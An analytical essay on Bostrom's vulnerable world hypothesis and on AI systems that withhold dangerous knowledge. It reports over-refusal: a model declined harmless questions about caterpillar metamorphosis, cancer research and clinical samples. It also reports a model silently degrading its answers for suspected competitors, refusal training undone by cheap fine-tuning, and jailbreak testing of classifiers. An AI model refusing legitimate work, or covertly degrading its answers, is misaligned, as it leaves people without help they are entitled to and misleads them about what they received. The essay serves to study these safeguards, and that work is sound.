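# AI gatekeepers of dangerous knowledge and Bostrom's four types of civilizational vulnerability

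## Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability and the idea of an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that continued invention will at some point produce a technology that devastates civilization by default, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals or governing states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted such technologies into four types by who would cause the disaster and why. His main remedies are surveillance close enough to catch any would-be attacker and a global authority able to overrule states. A milder remedy is now imaginable because many people turn to AI systems for knowledge, and an AI could refuse to pass on dangerous knowledge or to look for it. How much this would improve safety depends on the type of vulnerability, because knowledge plays a different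 part in each.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful technology policy. People keep drawing balls and cannot put them back. He defines technology broadly, so a scientific idea, an organizational technique or an ideology could also be a black ball.

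Bostrom illustrates a civilizational vulnerability by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. That difficulty helps explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

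In this "easy nukes" version of history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret. But few colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the secret gets out. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs guess what the ban is for, and someone who opposes it publishes. Laboratory staff leak, spies steal, and scientists abroad work it out for themselves. Confiscating the ingredients also fails, since glass and metal are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens start destroying cities. The remnants of government enforce a ban on glass with house raids, paid informants and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into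 factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis and its doubters

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. A great many people and states act largely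 for money, power, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great sacrifice to themselves.

By Bostrom's definition, civilization is devastated if 15 per cent of humanity dies, if world GDP falls by more than half and stays down for over ten years, or if something equally bad happens. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent at most. He deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction, at a harm just large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Even someone who deeply distrusts government surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

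Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was more skeptical. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking, and he worried that reasoning from extreme, unlikely cases leads to bad policy. His point about data counts more against a gradual worsening than against a black ball, which would show up as a sudden jump after an uneventful record. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, named the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they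 are now. He treats the two views as ends of a continuum. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, and his answer is pessimistic. He thinks artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would very likely find "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive technologies that could end humanity.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

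A Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. An example is a bomb that anyone can build from household objects. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this case qualifies. It would qualify if a year's work let the same five people release a disease that kills billions, because a single success anywhere would be enough.

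Bostrom's argument for Type-1 vulnerability depends on the size of the world's population. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each could destroy one city, civilization would not last, even if they had no common plan or organization.

A Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the side that attacks first destroys the other's nuclear arsenal and survives mostly unharmed, so mutual fear could be enough to start the war.

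In a Type-2b vulnerability, "worse global warming", no single actor can do much harm, but very many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, where ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

Finally, in a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to unintended devastation. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

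| Type | Who acts | Do they mean harm? | What makes disaster the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals and small groups from the apocalyptic residual | Yes | Ease: destruction is within reach of too many people |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | They knowingly take a destructive or very risky step, often from fear or self-interest | Incentive: the step pays, or seems to |
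| Type-2b | Very many ordinary people, firms and states | No, the harm is a side effect | Incentive: each small act pays |
| Type-0 | Well-meaning users of a new technology | No | A hidden risk: users misjudge costs and benefits |

Bostrom's types differ largely in the motives they depend on. Only somebody with very unusual values would blow up a city when doing so would also do him great harm, so Type-1 becomes dangerous when the means spread so widely that a few such people are bound to have them. Both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability depend on motives that nearly everyone shares. A handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm if only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would choose to. They become dangerous when an ordinary government, reasoning in an ordinary way, would launch one.

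Type-0 is harder to distinguish, because an accident can also result from a race. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, had known of a 1 per cent chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and had gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class the resulting catastrophe as Type-2a, even though nobody wanted it, because rivalry led them to take the risk. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, in which the people in charge would proceed even if they were perfectly coordinated with everyone else, because they mistakenly believe the benefits outweigh the harms.

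Withholding knowledge might help against Type-1 vulnerabilities by keeping the means of destruction from a lone attacker. It may also help against Type-2 vulnerabilities, even though states have their own scientists and drivers already know how to drive. A safe first strike, for example, depends on technology that somebody has to discover before any state can have an incentive to use it.

### Policing, governance and the Panopticon

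Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: halting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing, and global governance. He has limited hopes for the first two. Halting all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks success would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities unless it reached almost every member of the apocalyptic residual.

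Preventive policing, in Bostrom's sense, is a state's ability to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a seriously illegal act, with extremely high reliability, even when they don't fear punishment. It is the main answer to Type-1. It does little for Type-2a, where the dangerous actor is the state itself, and Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may have made past wars between states worse. For Type-2a he looks to global governance, which could order every state to dismantle the weapons and could send inspectors to check. Global governance is also the main answer to Type-2b, where the main difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the necessary law. In "worse global warming", a state doesn't need to catch each polluter in the act, because emissions build up slowly and the law can deal with offenders afterwards.

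Some cases call for both remedies. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, and an authority above the state would have to compel it to do so. Type-0 doesn't fit either remedy well, because its victims would have agreed to go ahead. Bostrom says that more caution by whoever reaches a technology first could help, but only if less cautious people don't follow with the same technology.

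Bostrom illustrates what policing this reliable could involve with a sketch called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device covered in cameras and microphones. It uploads video and sound continuously, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software forwards the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can demand an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the annual cost per person were about $140. That figure is an assumption, not a forecast, but he expects falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing to make the system affordable before long.

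A blogger could explain tomorrow how anyone can use some newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction, and states might then have only days or even hours to react. That is too little time to build a surveillance system, so one would need to exist beforehand, at least on standby. Any tyrant who took over could then use it, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He takes no position on whether the protection would be worth that risk, and says only that the hypothesis is one real reason in favor. Nielsen finds it far from clear that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and suspects that there are other solutions.

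### A cheaper candidate

An AI knowledge gatekeeper, as the term is used here, is an AI that many people rely on for knowledge and that withholds what it judges too dangerous to share. It is one measure to try before issuing freedom tags, the wearable surveillance devices Bostrom describes. A gatekeeper can withhold disclosure, which means refusing to pass on dangerous knowledge that already exists somewhere, or to apply it for a user. It can also withhold discovery, which means declining to look for, or to reveal, dangerous knowledge that no person yet has.

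Early versions of an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make a virus progressively more harmful, according to CityNews's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments, so even refusals that work as intended can hold back useful medical research.

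An AI can deliberately avoid dangerous discoveries only if it has some clue beforehand about which ones are dangerous. Bostrom's simple urn offers no such clues, because the color of each ball is a complete surprise. When he discusses slowing down dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones, he has to give the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so that someone can feel something about a ball before pulling it out. In a true Type-0 case there are no clues, so the AI has no basis for avoiding the discovery.

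A gatekeeper is more appealing than the Panopticon because it puts no cameras on anybody, acts only on what people bring to the AI, and relies on AI that developers are building anyway. But it may be more intrusive in one respect, because it limits what people can learn, perhaps without their noticing, whereas the Panopticon leaves them free to learn what they like while it watches them. In LMU Munich's article *The other side of AI safety*, researchers warn that the tools for making an AI withhold information can also turn it into a censor. One of them, Phil Hackemann, points out that an AI that refuses a question may well have the knowledge and be withholding it by design.

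An AI gatekeeper would withhold information that poses what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, for instance because it would enable someone to cause harm. Information hazards are awkward for governments because fully explaining the danger to the public can itself spread it. In the easy-nukes story, for example, Roosevelt could not have told the country why he was closing its physics departments.

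Bostrom is pessimistic about controlling such information. He was considering control by governments, journals and scientists, not by an AI, and he concluded that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure". Preventing the information from spreading may well be infeasible, and someone could independently rediscover even a perfectly kept secret. He notes that American law treats information on nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, but that most secrecy rules protect military plans and intelligence, and few cover science in general. American agencies tried and failed to block strong encryption methods dating from the 1970s and 1980s. Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold results on fission, but others refused. When scientists debated whether to publish certain studies of bird flu, the debate seems to have drawn more attention to the results than quiet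 publication would have. Bostrom adds that the known cases are probably a biased sample, because a truly successful suppression might leave no public trace.

A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If each of $n$ people who hold a secret would independently publish it with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 per cent and 300 people, that is about 95 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call a version of this the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people judge the same question separately, whoever is most mistaken about the risk effectively makes the decision.

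Some of these reasons apply less strongly to an AI than to a community of physicists. Szilard had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues, but an AI can decline to help without persuading anyone. If an AI makes a discovery and withholds it, no group of 300 people knows about it. The relevant $n$ is then closer to the number of separate AI developers whose systems could make the same discovery, which could be small for a while.

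Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives reasons to expect that it won't stay small, or at least that developers won't all draw the line in the same place. He doubts that national militaries or many open-source groups will accept an AI with a sanitized view of the world. He also thinks unrestricted systems will remain easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, whereas the boundary between safe and dangerous truths depends on social agreement that keeps shifting. He doesn't think a developer can simply leave out the dangerous parts of science either, since quantum mechanics helped lead to modern medicine and semiconductors as well as nuclear weapons.

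This is a strong argument that gatekeeping would eventually break down, but it includes no estimate of how long that would take. The length of the delay matters a good deal. Bostrom says that shifting a dangerous technology's arrival by a month could be important if the technology would pose a significant risk every month until effective defenses are in place.

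## How an AI withholds knowledge, how the knowledge gets out, and when withholding prevents harm

When an AI withholds disclosure, a determined person may still find the knowledge in a journal, a laboratory notebook or a government file. But if it withholds discovery, no such source exists, and a would-be attacker has to wait until somebody else makes the discovery.

Withholding discoveries was a theoretical matter while AI systems mostly rearranged what people had already written, but it became a practical one once they began finding unknown software flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a result that Anthropic passed on from an unnamed security firm. Every other frontier model the firm tested had missed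 one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) An attacker may already have known about a few of those bugs. An AI was the first to find the others, and someone then had to decide whom to tell, since the same information helps a software company repair a flaw and a criminal exploit it.

Anthropic lets Mythos search for software flaws but restricts who can ask it to do so. A stricter gatekeeper would refuse to search at all, but any flaws would then remain in the software for someone else to find. In cybersecurity, at least, refusing to search is therefore a poor policy unless everyone else refuses too.

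### Five ways to withhold

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Nielsen describes how the Arc Institute, a research organization, did this with Evo 2, a model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. Arc left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The resulting model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and is extremely poor at generating them. But gene therapy uses modified viruses to carry genes into human cells, so researchers in that field need some of what Arc left out and have a good reason to put it back. Arc released the model and its training code openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that people could reverse the exclusion quickly. The model's developers also warned that further training might reverse it.

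Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues got a more encouraging result with language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Then they tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times better than models given protections after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter removed.

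A developer can also let a model learn nearly everything and then train it to refuse. LMU's article on AI safety and censorship lists human feedback, evaluation systems and predefined guidelines among the ways to do this. Refusal training stops people who simply ask, probably including most who act on impulse. But the knowledge is still in the model, so the protection lasts only as long as the trained behavior does. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose work Nielsen cites, found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Refusal training also hinders honest users whenever their questions resemble dangerous ones.

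Filters add protection outside the model. Anthropic's are classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests, and the company relied on them when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers, an older and weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the filters were tuned conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that gets past the filters on every subject. This is good evidence that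 the filters stop casual attackers, but weaker evidence that they stop a patient one, who needs to get past them on only one subject.

The burden was also very uneven, which the 5 per cent average doesn't show. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Most sessions don't involve biology, so this barely changed the average. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots that users had posted of Fable 5 declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list open questions in cancer research. The model's notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

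In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules and cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though it still blocks most biology research tasks. If the new safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, as Anthropic says, the blocks it removed were not preventing harm.

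Biology is hard to filter because the same work can heal or harm. Constantin cites live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from toxins in snake venom. Anthropic says malicious users exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research. A classifier that has only the text can't tell the two apart, so the developer has to choose whether to err toward refusing legitimate requests or answering dangerous ones. Refusing nearly all of virology does have one advantage over refusing only the dangerous questions, because the refusals don't show people which questions are dangerous.

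Filtering can also reduce users' privacy. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks, although paying customers could opt out of data retention with earlier models. iTnews also reports that Fable 5 becomes less useful, without notifying the user, if it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. A developer could use the same safeguard to withhold dangerous science. This would avoid revealing which knowledge is dangerous, but it would also give honest scientists bad answers they had no reason to distrust. Sarah Ball, one of the LMU researchers, argues that users should be able to understand what an AI provides, withholds or refuses to answer.

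Vetted access depends on who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an arrangement in which everyone can use Fable, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Bostrom suggested a similar measure for biotechnology in 2019, in which a small number of closely monitored providers would make DNA to order so that people wouldn't buy their own synthesis machines. Vetting keeps out an anonymous attacker, but not an employee of an approved organization who turns out to be dangerous. It also keeps out honest people who have no institution to vouch for them.

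Restricting access to a small group of approved users can also limit the benefits for everyone else. In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its access program for cyber defenders, from about 50 organizations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organizations hardly helps the industry as a whole, because most defenders still can't match attackers' speed. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by letting its business customers use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws, even if it hasn't approved them for the model itself. These customers get help with one defensive task but can't ask the model whatever they like.

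Finally, a developer can keep a model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was using a model it called Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was then slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic had recently found its own classifiers below the standard that more capable models require. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei explains that the company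 paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.

Keeping a model private prevents all outsiders from using it, including doctors and engineers as well as attackers. The developer's staff can still ask it anything, and the company owns whatever it discovers. A private model therefore concentrates dangerous knowledge among a few people, and its safety depends on how well they guard it.

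### How the knowledge gets out

Even a well-guarded secret can be lost if someone else works it out. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Perfect security at the American laboratories would therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by no more than that, even though the project required enormous factories as well as knowledge.

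AI may shorten such delays for discoveries that need no factory. In the security firm's results, other models missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. If a gatekeeper had withheld all of those bugs, at least one other model would still have found each of the remaining five in six. Anthropic also tested how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model tested with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. Published flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, and both models come from the same company, so the overlap between competing developers could be smaller. Still, withholding a software flaw seems to keep it secret only until another capable model examines the same code.

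Rivals rarely take long to match a leading AI model. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A rival may also set different limits on what its model will share. In 2025 Nielsen observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model appeared to have few or no safeguards against biological misuse.

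If a rival developer releases its model's weights, the numbers set by training, it can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and ignore any filter the developer runs on its own computers. Esvelt's group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however strong the safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to doubt that every safeguard would fail, since models that never learned the dangerous material proved much harder to corrupt. But this helps only if the developers of open models choose to keep that material out of training.

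*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates from general benchmark scores that the best open model is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models trail the best AI by more than Raschka's estimate. These figures suggest that a gatekeeper's refusal to explain something its model already understands will matter for some months, perhaps a year, until a downloadable model can explain it.

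A user refused by one model can easily switch to another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small comparison from September 2026, in which a researcher put a colleague's question about preparing clinical samples to six models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all four open models, which took three to 27 minutes. The colleague, an expert in the subject, scored the best open-model answers at 85 per cent and Opus 5's at 75 per cent. One of the best answers, from a DeepSeek model, cost five cents. The comparison used one harmless question and one grader. It shows that the refusal hindered an honest scientist and kept nothing secret, but it doesn't show how well the open models would have handled a dangerous request.

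Thieves can bypass a gatekeeper. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the knowledge in them without the filters, which run separately. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The repairs are reassuring, but they also give an idea of how many security issues a large company can have without knowing it. Protecting the weights was also one of the main reasons Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a separate decision from the pause on releases. Illicit distillation is a slower kind of theft that doesn't require access to the weights. The thief collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them.

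People also illicitly resell access to AI models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers apparently used AI more for labor than for secret knowledge, so a gatekeeper that withheld only novel methods would have made little difference to them.

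### The arithmetic of a shared secret

A leak from any one holder is enough to end a secret. Thieves and careless staff cause some leaks, but well-meaning holders are also a danger because of the unilateralist's curse. If several developers have made the same finding, the one most optimistic about publishing it may go ahead, and the others can't undo it. The more developers there are, the further the most optimistic estimate tends to be from the truth.

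Suppose ten holders each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking the secret in any given year, independently of one another and of what happened in earlier years. Over ten years there are 100 occasions for a leak, and the secret survives only if nobody leaks on any of them:

$$0.98^{10 \times 10} = 0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

The secret has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting the decade, even though each holder has a 98 per cent chance of keeping it in any given year. After three and a half years, it is more likely than not to have leaked.

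A secret is much more likely to last when fewer parties hold it. A single holder with the same yearly risk of 2 per cent has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping the secret for ten years, and three holders have a 55 per cent chance. Halving the yearly risk to 1 per cent for each of ten holders raises their chance only to 37 per cent. A developer whose AI withholds a discovery may start out as the only holder, but loses that advantage as rivals make the same discovery.

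The 13 per cent chance that the secret is kept assumes that the ten holders decide independently. If they tend to make the same judgments, their leaks will tend to coincide, and the chance is higher. Holders can also weaken the curse by agreeing that none will publish unless most of them favor it. To agree, they must know about one another, which is difficult when each is hiding what it has found.

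### Are guardrails bound to fail?

Nielsen thinks this kind of spread is inevitable in the long run. In his view, restrictions depend on social agreement, which shifts, and the techniques developers use to make a model safe also make it easier for others to build a less safe one. Some of them will have respectable reasons. A military research agency might want an unrestricted biological model for defense, or a drug company might want one for gene therapy. One superintelligence could refuse every dangerous request without changing the outcome, because people would take their requests to another.

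Nielsen would rather protect the surroundings, as societies do with fire. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including on safer materials and on meeting building codes, and he points out that nobody tries to make matches that won't light. Building codes took a long time to develop, though. If a dangerous technology arrived before the equivalent protection, even an unstable gatekeeper could be worth having for the months or years it lasted.

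A more ambitious reply to Nielsen is that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want, could foresee which lines of research lead to danger and decline to follow them. It might accept a general principle, such as not developing any technology that human institutions can't yet handle. People have sometimes shown this kind of foresight. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction several years before anyone discovered fission. More recently, scientists working toward mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, concluded that such organisms might escape immune defenses. Nielsen reports that many of them publicly explained the danger and abandoned the work before anyone had made one. An AI that understood science better than these scientists did should be able to see at least as far ahead.

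But foresight doesn't always work. In the 2000s, researchers altering a mouse virus accidentally made it lethal even to vaccinated mice. A superintelligence would presumably be less prone to such mistakes, but it would explore much faster and so have more chances to make them. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also told any malicious reader which organism to think about. An AI avoids this side effect if it silently declines.

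The reply therefore answers only part of Nielsen's argument. It shows that a gatekeeper could draw a sensible line without waiting for society to agree on one, but not that other AIs would draw the same line. For that, the aligned system would have to be far ahead of its rivals, or governments and companies would have to impose similar limits on them. Amodei is more hopeful than Nielsen about imitation. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because employees, customers and the media reward them. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well work on firms competing for the same engineers, but it's not obvious how it would influence a military laboratory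 or an anonymous group retraining a downloaded model. Amodei also wants legislation, which would cover American companies that don't adopt such practices voluntarily.

Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, because their number grows exponentially as knowledge advances. This strengthens the case for withholding discovery. If a dangerous technology is one short step from ordinary research, as many software flaws are, somebody else will probably find it soon. But if it lies many unusual steps away, an AI that declines to go in that direction might leave it undiscovered for a very long time. Withholding could therefore keep the remoter dangers undiscovered for decades after open-weight models catch up. The worst dangers may not be remote, though, and Nielsen himself thinks it very likely that superintelligence would find simple and cheap ones.

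### Can reasoning alone produce dangerous knowledge?

A developer could see and control the laboratory if its AI had to run experiments to learn anything dangerous, but an AI that could learn by reasoning alone might produce dangerous knowledge in the middle of ordinary work. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Hendrik Luuk (2026) takes the opposite view for the physical sciences in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He argues that a prediction becomes knowledge only after somebody confirms it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

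Luuk makes the point with a simple model of research. At each step an investigator picks one hypothesis to test. With probability $\beta$, which stands for intelligence, the investigator picks the best one available. Otherwise the pick is random, and it succeeds with probability $r$, the share of hypotheses that are any good. The chance of a productive pick is then

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

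Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good and each test takes a month. A superintelligent investigator with $\beta = 0.9$ has a 91 per cent chance of success on each test and waits about 1.1 months on average. An ordinary one with $\beta = 0.1$ has a 19 per cent chance and waits about 5.3 months. The superintelligent investigator is nearly five times faster, and it can never be more than $0.9/0.1 = 9$ times faster, however rare good hypotheses become. Neither investigator can average less than one month per success, because every success requires a test.

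In Luuk's simulations, even an investigator who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where each test was 100 times quicker. The gap follows almost directly from the assumed test times, so the simulations illustrate his argument but aren't independent evidence for it. Luuk acknowledges that they don't represent real AI systems and that they leave out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, which is what's in dispute.

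He allows two exceptions: mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and software, where experiments run at the speed of a computer. AI has already produced results in subjects close to mathematics. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 worked largely on its own to finish a calculation about black holes in very small model universes, which physicists had found too laborious to complete in 2003. Nobody had to build anything to check it. In cybersecurity, an AI can both find a possible flaw and confirm it, so it can produce dangerous knowledge through reasoning and quick computer tests alone.

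The case is less clear in biology and chemistry, where the results of past experiments are already in the literature and an AI can combine them without running new ones. Nielsen warns that several moderately worrying discoveries can add up to something much worse, even if nobody who made them saw the connection. He also points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and similar AI systems surpassed the best human scientists using public data. Luuk's definition of knowledge is also probably too strict for a gatekeeper, because an attacker can take a correct but unconfirmed idea and confirm it himself. Szilard's chain reaction was only an idea in 1933, and he had good reason to worry about it.

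So a gatekeeper for biology should withhold a promising dangerous hypothesis, even though most such hypotheses would fail in the laboratory. By Luuk's argument, an attacker who gets an untested plan from another AI still has to spend time, money and skill finding out whether it works, as does a rival developer trying to repeat the discovery. Withholding a finding should therefore keep it from others longer in fields where tests are slow and expensive than in software.

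### Four conditions for withholding to prevent harm

Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen offers a test for when an AI prevents a disaster by withholding knowledge. The safeguards and leaks described above suggest four conditions, all of which have to hold.

1. **The harmful actor lacks the knowledge.** Withholding can't take away what somebody already knows. It also does little if the actor knows enough but is short of materials, money or practical skill, which is why trials of how much AI helps novices matter so much. For a discovery that no person has made, this condition holds automatically.

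2. **The actor can't get the knowledge elsewhere in time.** "In time" means before defenses are ready, or before the actor gives up or gets caught. An open model that arrives six months later defeats the gatekeeper if a vaccine or a software repair needs a year, but not if it needs three months. Anthropic said its tests of Fable 5 found capabilities that a would-be bioweapon maker couldn't find anywhere else, Constantin reports. That was a reason for strict filters in the summer of 2026, and it will stop being true of those particular capabilities once a less careful developer catches up.

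3. **The actor can't overrule the gatekeeper.** A lone attacker has to persuade or trick the AI, whereas its developer can simply change the filters or retrain it, and a government may be able to order the developer to do so. A thief who has taken the weights is in much the same position as the developer. A refusal binds only those who lack this kind of power over the system.

4. **The gatekeeper can recognize the danger.** When the AI withholds disclosure, it has to tell a dangerous request from the many honest ones that look like it. When it withholds discovery, it has to see where a line of research is heading before it arrives. If it sets its threshold low, it refuses questions about caterpillars, and if it sets the threshold high, it eventually helps with something terrible.

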